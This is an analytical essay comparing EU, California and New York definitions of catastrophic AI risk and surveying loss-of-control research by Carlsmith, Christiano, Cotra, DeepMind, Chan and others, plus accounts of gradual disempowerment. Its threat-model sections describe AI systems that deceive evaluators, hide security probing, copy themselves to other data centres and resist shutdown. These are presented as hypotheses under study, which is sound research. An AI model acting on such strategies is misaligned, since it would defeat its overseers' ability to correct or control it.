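For each risk, providers write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for the modelling. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", but the Code names no modelling method that would qualify. It is more specific about tests, giving examples such as studies of human uplift, and about estimates, which can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate".

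Suppose two companies model the same biological risk. One estimates a range of probabilities for each step in a chain and multiplies them. The other writes a careful story about an attacker and concludes that the risk is moderate. Both could claim to have used the state of the art, and the EU's AI Office would find little in the text to help it decide between them.

It makes some sense to leave the method open, since one fixed by name in 2025 might have been out of date within a year. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most effective methods is still "an evolving challenge", and they invoke the precautionary principle where the data don't yet allow a complete risk assessment. But a demand to go beyond best practice works well only if people agree on what best practice is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the field's technical foundations,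 still describes setting thresholds for intolerable risk as an emerging area. Fry objects more fundamentally that some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of a risk. If so, even a state-of-the-art estimate could be little more than a guess.

The Code also lets companies decide how much risk is tolerable. A provider may go ahead only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, as CSET explains, it must keep adding safeguards and reassessing until it does. But the provider writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and justifies them to the AI Office. Of the two decisions that Fry describes, the EU has made the one about who or what is at risk and mostly delegated the one about how much risk is tolerable.

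### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 is much more specific. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) records. In the archive copy, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's AI will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the AI does one of three things:

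- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the state's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

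These figures are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so an event could be a catastrophe under California's definition and still be too small for OpenAI's framework. Legislators chose the figure of 50 and seem to have changed it during drafting. A California Assembly committee analysis of what appears to be an earlier version of the bill gives a threshold of more than 100 people. The Assembly analysis of September 2025 gives the present figure of 50.

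The list of causes has some odd gaps. A cyberattack counts only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. Taken literally, this excludes an attack in which a criminal gang directs an AI system throughout as it shuts down a hospital network, whereas the EU's Code plainly includes AI that makes such attacks easier for criminals. A chatbot that helps someone plan an ordinary bombing doesn't seem to fit any of the three causes either, even if the bomb kills 200 people. And because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition also excludes a million small frauds and any gradual loss of human influence.

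SB 53 also sets a baseline for uplift by excluding the risk from information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general AI such as the one behind a chatbot). A developer can therefore exclude information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot. This is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which lets the company argue that its systems add little to the risk that others already pose.

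Companies must report incidents that fall far short of 50 casualties. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which can be a loss of control that injures one person. An incident with no victim also counts if an AI system, outside a test meant to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and thereby demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state can therefore collect evidence about loss of control without waiting for a disaster. Under the AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health is likewise enough for a "serious incident".

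New York's RAISE Act uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU and California definitions differ on nearly every point:

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | The public, people's fundamental rights and society as a whole | People and owners of property |
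| How much harm | "Significant", with no figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident |
| By what cause | Any cause, with four risks that providers always assess | Weapons help, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or evasion of control |
| Compared with what | Less advanced AI | Sources other than foundation models |
| Which AI systems | Those that match the most advanced; presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Foundation models above 10²⁶ training calculations; further duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

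### Why regulators want their own definitions

Companies had already published frameworks when these governments acted, but legislators had good reasons not to simply adopt the companies' categories. Regulators are responsible for people who never bought the product and had no say in its release, and companies have little reason to count some of the harms those people may suffer. For example, a developer loses nothing obvious if its chatbot makes strangers easier to identify from their photographs. A developer is also especially badly placed to treat concentration of power as a harm when it may be the one gaining the power. The California legislature's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, give another reason. The major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

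Laws also need terms that a court can apply. The amount of computing power used in training is a poor measure of danger, and a company's revenue is a worse one, but outsiders can check both. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how simple they are, whether outsiders can verify them, and whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no threshold for computing power, and the boundary moves with the AI's tools, permissions and surroundings. This probably better describes what makes an AI system dangerous, but a developer could hardly use it to work out its legal duties in advance. The White House accord of September 2026 needs precise definitions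 less because it is voluntary.

These arguments justify having public definitions, but the existing ones don't address the total risk from all developers together, which a government is the obvious body to look at. California defines catastrophic risk by what one developer's AI contributes to one incident, and the EU's Code has each provider assess its own AI.

### The most advanced AI, and fundamental rights

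The best-developed criticism of the EU's approach is that it ties systemic risk to the most advanced AI. Hacker and colleagues start from finance, where a systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than one part of it. In the bank runs of the 1930s, one failure set off the next, and no individual bank had to be large or sophisticated for this to happen. Hacker and colleagues think AI can cause harm in the same way. If hundreds of employers screen applicants with products built on one biased AI, the bias affects the whole labour market, whether or not that AI is among the most advanced.

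Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. On the first, the kind of risk must exist only in the most advanced AI. This would exclude many risks, since older systems can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. On the second, the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced AI than in other AI. On the third, the risk need only come from a capability that the most advanced AI has, such as writing text, even if lesser systems have it too. They would prefer something like the third, but conclude that the second reading is the best fit for the Act, the Code and the Commission's guidelines.

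As a result, a risk can be high and still not be systemic if older AI poses it to roughly the same degree. Hacker and colleagues give the example of image generators that produce fake nude pictures of real people, which have done serious harm despite being far from the frontier. An AI system could also stop posing a systemic risk because a better one came out, even if it was still in use and just as harmful. The fixed presumption at 10²⁵ calculations reduces this problem for large systems but not for small ones.

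Their second complaint is that fundamental rights are missing from the Code's four specified risks, apart from a mention under harmful manipulation. The drafters chose to leave them out. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts included infringements of fundamental rights, and the drafters "seesawed" over the definition. Each provider can still include rights in the list of other risks it draws up for itself, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies and the AI Office will give them much attention there. The Code's rules support that doubt, because providers must define measurable tiers based on the AI's capabilities for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable. Fry argues more generally that definitions of risk reflect dominant views about whose interests matter, and so tend to exclude marginalised groups.

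Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that any law needs a limited scope. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may reasonably apply the duties only to certain AI systems, whether to spare small companies, give a clear rule or concentrate enforcement where it matters most. They object to building that limit into the definition of the risk, which implies that less capable AI couldn't pose it. California also confines its definition of catastrophic risk to frontier AI, but its legislature acknowledged in its findings that AI developed by smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

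A second reply is that EU law protects fundamental rights elsewhere. The AI Act has separate rules requiring companies to manage risks to rights in "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education and policing. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights, however advanced their technology is. It makes sense to look for discrimination in hiring when an employer uses the AI. But some of these rules don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

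### Familiar threats first

Governments also seem to act fastest when an AI risk resembles a security threat they already know. For example, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that an American executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt by 1 August a voluntary framework for reviewing AI before release, and to develop classified tests that determine which AI counts as a "covered frontier model". Those tests cover only cyber capabilities. The federal government's testing agreements with the major AI companies are only slightly wider, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

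A focus on security can leave out even traditional dangers. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that terrorists may use AI for attacks outside those categories, and that there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how leading AI systems respond to people who want help with terrorism. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans when its investigators asked, including plans for mass-casualty bombings in American cities. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes that finding and also draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had used AI to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. None of these cases has reached the scale of a catastrophe, but the article warns that such small gains add up.

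In their defence, governments have staff and classified knowledge for exactly these threats. So much knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified that if governments don't study that risk, no one will. Cyber risk was also the sensible priority for 2026, given the number of real break-ins by AI systems that year. California and the EU's Code are a large exception to the pattern, since both include loss of control, which no police force or army has dealt with before. The criticism is therefore strongest against American federal policy. It also applies to the treatment of harms that build up slowly, which California's definition excludes and the EU's allows but doesn't specifically require anyone to model.

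### Researchers borrow the legal thresholds

Researchers have begun to use the legal thresholds in their own work. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of AI-enabled terrorism, an exercise in which analysts imagine that a disaster has happened and work out how it came about. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, says he and his colleagues took their thresholds for a major event from frontier AI laws. They define such an event as a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

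The study seems to have taken the figures from California's SB 53 without the law's list of causes. An ordinary bombing planned with a chatbot would count in the study, although it doesn't appear to be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Leaving out the causes suits a study of terrorism, but the study's warnings and the law's duties then cover different events, even though both use the same figures.

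Casper expects a major event eventually, and thinks there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He is more confident about cyberattacks than about biological or chemical attacks, on which there is less open research. He thinks the most likely source is either a poorly protected commercial system or an "open-weight" one, which anyone can download and modify. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight system costs a few thousand dollars at most, and he says a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 versions that users have already uncensored. Open systems are about six months behind the best closed ones.

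If that is right, tying the definition of risk to the most advanced AI is a problem for security as well as for fundamental rights. Officials may pay the most attention to a dangerous capability while a few companies control it, and less once it is no longer advanced, which may be about when it becomes freely available.

Forecasts that borrow their thresholds from the law let a legislator see immediately how they relate to it. But these thresholds treat an event with 51 serious injuries the same as one with a million deaths. In an invented example, one AI system creates a 1% chance per year of an attack with 60 victims, and another creates a 0.01% chance per year of an attack with a million. The first is 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the law defines it, but its expected harm is 0.6 victims a year, compared with 100 for the second.

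*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites the same legal definition but proposes expected harm as the basic measure for misuse. It breaks each risk into representative scenarios, separates the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds, and looks for measurable signs, such as test scores, that an AI system is adding more. For cyberattacks, it calibrates the result with public data on past incidents. It uses a different approach for AI systems that automate AI research, where no human attacker is trying to cause harm.

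## Researchers who expect loss of control over AI systems

The EU's Code and California's SB 53 both list loss of control as a danger, but neither explains why an AI system would evade control. Researchers had worked on that explanation for years before legislators took an interest. The researchers' threat model starts with a well-meaning company training an AI system to be useful.

### Why an AI system might seek power

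*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the most careful statement of the argument. It concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand their situation well enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Developers have commercial reasons to build such systems, since an assistant is worth more if it can plan a long project.

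Training might give such a system an aim that its developers didn't intend. As with the utility maximiser, power and resources help with almost any aim, so a system that plans well will tend to seek them even if its aim isn't sinister.

In *Threat Model Literature Review*, Shah illustrates this with an AI system that aims to have as many paperclips as possible. It could print gibberish forever, which produces no paperclips. It could order a million paperclips with its developer's money, but the developer would notice and turn it off. Or it could do whatever people asked while it secretly looked for security flaws, copy itself to other data centres, make sure nobody could turn it off, and only then make paperclips. A system that ranks these plans purely by the number of paperclips will pick the last one. The review concedes that a system might be less likely to think of this plan because it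 is much more complicated than the other two, but other dangerous plans are short.

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the people cleaning it. The AI system would work against the people trying to stop it, possibly with more skill than they have.

Developers would try to prevent this, but Carlsmith argues that each obvious remedy is hard. They could build narrow systems with short-term goals, but they have strong incentives to build general ones. They could use a system only in situations where they know it behaves well, but a more capable system has more options in every situation. They could also correct a system after release, but one with long-term aims has a reason to behave well until it can no longer be corrected. Competition makes these problems worse if the safer methods cost more.

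He doesn't think failure is certain. He finds it plausible that AI systems will cause increasingly severe accidents that people manage to contain, and that these accidents will lead to recalls, new laws or even international bans. High-profile accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power, and countries have largely avoided human cloning. So the argument depends on guesses about how people will react as well as on claims about AI systems.

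### Two ways to train the wrong aim

The argument also needs a reason to expect unintended aims, and researchers usually give two.

Specification gaming happens when training feedback rewards the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over, so it scored well without finishing the race.

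Shah's pandemic scenario is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but does not pursue the intended aim. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system on a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system still ran competently to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin.

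Better feedback would have fixed the boat's behavior but not the failure in the platform game, because every reward in that game's training was correct. To prevent that failure, the researchers would have had to think of moving the coin during training. With a much more capable system, developers would have to anticipate every difference that might matter between training and the world.

Neither system sought power, though, and the boat's behavior in the lagoon was far from a takeover. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers experiments, conceptual arguments and expert opinion, and describes the evidence for extreme forms of misaligned power-seeking as "concerning but inconclusive".

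### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table shows each of his figures raised by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with all three properties | 65% | 75% |
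| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to release | 40% | 50% |
| 4. Some released systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% |
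| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12.7% |

The product of Carlsmith's six figures is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the individual premises.

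Someone who preferred the last column would seem to disagree only slightly with Carlsmith on each premise, but their result is about two and a half times his. Lowering the probability of every premise by ten percentage points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low-end and high-end estimates give results ranging from about 1% to about 40%.

This sensitivity bears on a dispute about whether chains of premises understate risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about misaligned AI, calls the suspected error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and lists three ways such a calculation can mislead.

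People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the overall estimate. Someone who gives 90% to each of six premises ends up at 53%, but would end up at 28% if they split the same argument into twelve premises and gave each 90%.

It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Premise 5 matters only after AI systems have done more than a trillion dollars of damage and the world's precautions have failed. A forecaster who pictures today's world will probably give too low a figure.

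Finally, the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore describes his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

One reasonable defence of the method is that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events do depend on many conditions. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also mentions a bias in the other direction, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it.

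The total is too unstable to be much use as a forecast. The individual figures are more useful because they show where two people disagree. For example, someone who is certain of the first two premises but keeps the other figures gets a total of about 10%.

Even that requires people to mean the same thing by each premise. The DeepMind reviewers object that Carlsmith is vague about which capabilities a system must have, and that it can be difficult to tell whether a complex system is really planning. Carlsmith grants that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market, but warns that overly precise versions would exclude relevant scenarios. That seems a fair reply for a general argument about risk, but it doesn't help a safety team decide whether a system it has just trained is dangerous.

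### How ordinary training could produce such a system

The reviewers' other main objection is that Carlsmith's argument has no development model, which makes it hard to derive research projects from it. Two other accounts, one by Paul Christiano and one by Ajeya Cotra, start from how AI systems are trained.

In the story of influence-seeking AI that Christiano published in 2019, training searches through an enormous number of possible ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. Some of the candidates aim at influence, broadly defined to include control of weapons. An influence-seeking system that has no influence yet can best gain it by doing what its overseers want, so at first it scores as well as a system with the intended aim.

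As people hand over more work, pleasing the overseers stops being the best way to gain influence. There are probably visible failures, such as an AI-run corporation that steals the money it manages, but by then people depend on AI too heavily to withdraw it. Then, at a moment when society is especially vulnerable, one AI system does something catastrophic. The disruption makes other systems fail too, and people never regain control. (Christiano tells a second story, about a slow loss of influence, which doesn't need any system to seek power.)

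The reviewers thought that scaling up something like ordinary deep learning could plausibly lead to loss of control. But Christiano shows only that a deceptive strategy would score well. Many honest strategies would too, and he doesn't explain why training would find the deceptive one. The reviewers also asked why governments wouldn't simply keep people in charge of the armed forces.

Cotra's July 2022 account has more detail about training. In it, a company trains an AI system called Alex on large amounts of data, then improves it with human feedback on many tasks. Cotra assumes that companies race to build powerful AI, that this training method can produce it, and that companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

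The evaluators reward Alex for being competent and appearing safe. Alex becomes a creative planner, and comes to understand both that it is an AI system in training and how its evaluators think. It can then earn more reward by working out what they will approve of than by being consistently honest, because they sometimes approve of the wrong things. The company uses many copies of Alex for research and development, and people gradually lose the ability to check the work. If Alex aims at reward, it can secure that reward by taking control of the process that provides it. If it has picked up some other aim, power is useful for that too.

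Cotra's account also suggests why success with today's AI systems could mislead people. A company that trains away visible misbehaviour may have made its system safer, or may have taught it what the evaluators look for.

Cotra's title begins "Without specific countermeasures", and her conclusion depends on that condition. Her assumption about racing still looks reasonable, given that Anthropic cites competition as a reason not to promise to pause alone. Her assumption that developers would take only basic precautions looks less reasonable now. OpenAI, for example, goes further by monitoring all internal use of its AI systems that involves tools. So people who disagree about Cotra's account today mostly need to settle whether such precautions would work against a system that understands them.

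### DeepMind's consensus threat model

In a 2022 review, DeepMind's safety team sorted ten accounts of AI risk by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The causes were specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. The paths were a power-seeking AI system and a harmful interaction between many systems that people can't easily stop using. Five of the ten accounts, including those of Carlsmith, Christiano and Cotra, combined both causes with the power-seeking path. The team concluded that researchers agreed more about the source of the risk than their disputes suggested, but still disagreed about how hard the problem was and what would count as a solution.

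The team then asked how a catastrophe from misaligned AI would most likely come about, if one happened. Its answer was closest to Cotra's account. In the team's scenario, a mixture of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation in training produces an AI system that chooses plans by how well they serve an unintended aim. The system seeks power to achieve that aim and deceives its overseers along the way. Because the team assumed a catastrophe, someone who puts the risk at 1% can agree with its answer as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

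A critic on the Alignment Forum thought the consensus threat model assumed too much. The critic argued that training on human approval already rewards outputs that mislead people, whether or not the AI system has planned to deceive anyone. If companies then hand most of the economy to such systems, disaster could follow without any system plotting a takeover. The critic considered this scenario more probable because it requires fewer assumptions.

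A member of the team replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is no use to anybody. A good detail should cover much of the probability of doom and give researchers something to work on. Deliberate deception gives them something to work on because it implies that the AI system in some sense knows it is doing what its designers didn't intend. Researchers might be able to extract that knowledge. The team member also guessed that a catastrophe from misalignment was about twenty times as likely to involve explicit deception as not.

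That guess also assumes that a catastrophe occurs. Another forum writer argued that such deception had less than a 1% chance of arising by default in transformative AI, and both estimates could be right if catastrophes are rare. The critic is correct that adding details can't make a story more probable. But a research team chooses projects as well as making forecasts, and the more detailed threat model may be better for choosing projects even if it covers fewer possible disasters.

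Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, gives misaligned power-seeking as her central threat model. She told AI Impacts in *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* that her view of AI risk was based about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky and Soares present the most pessimistic recent version of this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

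Soares had explained part of the reasoning in an earlier argument that the DeepMind team reviewed. He expects an AI system's abilities to generalise suddenly to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and the methods that kept weaker systems on the intended aims to fail at the same point. He thinks being good at achieving things has a common structure, which doesn't determine what a system tries to achieve.

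The reviewers found little explicit argument for this beyond a comparison with human evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but when people came to understand that, they didn't adopt it as their goal. The comparison is suggestive, but AI developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to instill a goal that would survive such an insight. The reviewers also saw limited evidence of sudden jumps in machine learning, although Soares wouldn't necessarily expect them in weaker systems.

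*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is a more cautious statement. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

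Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips take years to manufacture. In this scenario, AI systems do a growing share of the research and produce better systems, which then do the next round. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

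Whether progress would speed up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

In a simple model, the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency and nothing else limits it. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the previous one, which is about 79% as long if *r* = 1.5 and about 19% longer if *r* = 0.8.

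Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

That result is heavily conditional. The estimates of *r* come from limited data. Nobody yet knows whether the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. If it does, the available data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows for feedback loops that only speed progress up by some multiple, or that quickly die out. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the current use of AI in research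 as ordinary tool use, comparable to replacing paper with spreadsheets. In the interviews for Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies.

The argument for loss of control doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith emphasised it less than earlier writers had. An explosion mainly affects whether people correct problems in time. Chan and colleagues warn that if humans do less of the AI research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults. A misaligned AI system could then corrupt the development of its successors or escape containment, and at the extreme, humanity could be marginalised or go extinct. Chan and colleagues don't claim that this is likely. AI systems might become superhuman in a few fields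 long before the rest, which would give people time to respond, and AI could also speed up safety research.

Their paper partly answers the objections to Carlsmith. It offers a model of AI development in which companies automate their own research, and it names a capability that companies already try to measure. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The figure is self-reported and measures automation rather than misalignment.

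### What could count against the argument

The remaining objection is that no test of behaviour seems able to refute the central claim, because an aligned AI system and one pretending to be aligned will both pass. If researchers count failed tests as evidence of misalignment but don't count passed tests as evidence of anything, no test result can weigh against the claim.

Researchers who hold the view have two replies. One is that evidence can come from an AI system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. If researchers can learn to read the system's aims from these, they could look for wrong aims early in training, before the system understands enough to hide them. This would be a real test, but it depends on tools that reliably reveal a system's aims.

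The other reply is that a takeover would probably not be the first sign of trouble. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before any trillion-dollar one, and Christiano's story also includes visible failures before the end. If companies gave increasingly capable AI systems long tasks and wide permissions for years and saw no unintended power-seeking, people who expect loss of control should lower their estimate of the risk, although a system that was patiently deceiving them would behave the same way. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of AI systems acting outside their intended scope, so they at least treat such incidents as evidence.

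The claim about an intelligence explosion is easier to test. A reliable estimate of *r* below 1, or proof that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, would be strong evidence against the software version. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, because estimating *r* requires those figures and much of the data exists only inside the companies.

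## Researchers who expect gradual harm or an ordinary technology

The argument for loss of control is about AI systems with unintended aims. Other researchers focus more on the companies, governments and markets that use AI, and think a disaster could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Some expect smaller harms to add up until society can't recover, or people to lose their influence gradually. Others worry that a company or government will use obedient AI systems to seize power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic, and expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout.

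### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

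The event that triggers a collapse can be fairly small. In an invented example, a country can keep its hospitals and banks running as long as no more than 30% of its power stations fail at once. Years of hacking, unrest and neglect lower that limit to 10%. An attack on 15% of the stations, which the country would once have survived, now causes a collapse.

Kasirzadeh sets her own scenario in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The disaster comes from many unrelated AI systems, rather than from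 a single one as in the paperclip story. Each system damages a few parts of society, and damage in one part makes the others more fragile.

She concludes that researchers shouldn't study "social" risks such as surveillance and misinformation separately from existential ones. She recommends central controls, like those on nuclear weapons, for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do to track systemic risk.

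One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. But the pandemic mainly shows that trouble spreads quickly. Economies largely recovered from it, so it gives little support to her claim of irreversibility, the part of her hypothesis that most needs support. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), accept that harms of this kind are extremely serious but consider them unlikely to be existential.

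Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations. Her hypothesis implies that, over the next few years, AI-related harms in different sectors will increasingly make one another worse and societies will recover less fully from each shock. She doesn't say how much less, and she leaves the critical thresholds to later work, so a few calm years would be only weak evidence against her hypothesis.

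### How a government stops needing its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how AI could cause harm without an attack or a sudden collapse. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' dependence on human labour and thought may matter even more. Employers who need workers have to pay them, which gives businesses a reason to make what those workers want. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems could do nearly all work more cheaply, most of that money would by default stop going to workers.

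Government is a good example of how the need for people weakens. Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens, so they have a reason to educate and listen to them. If taxes on wages and workers' spending provide 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike that halves that income costs the government 40% of its revenue, and it will probably negotiate. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and workers provide only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income. These states depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

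Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders or let others overthrow it. This limits how much the government can harm the groups they come from. AI-run surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken that limit, and might also let a government predict and stop protests before they put it under pressure.

If AI systems also draft and interpret legislation, politicians may ask them which laws to pass, and even what the law is. An oversight board could still review an AI system's decisions, but it might need more AI to understand them.

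The country could still be a pleasant place to live, with little crime or corruption, good public services and regular elections. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people have lost influence but not their standard of living. However, when citizens contribute little, a government can withdraw their rights without losing much. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

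This gradual harm can happen even if every AI system does what it is told. Each ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper and better than the staff it replaces, and a country that refuses falls behind its rivals. So Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is enough.

The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would address much of the harm in the simpler pathway Chin maps, in which AI displaces workers who then can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues worry that it would also leave citizens who used to fund the state dependent on it. More generally, they argue that when people use one institution to protect themselves from another, they become more vulnerable to the one protecting them.

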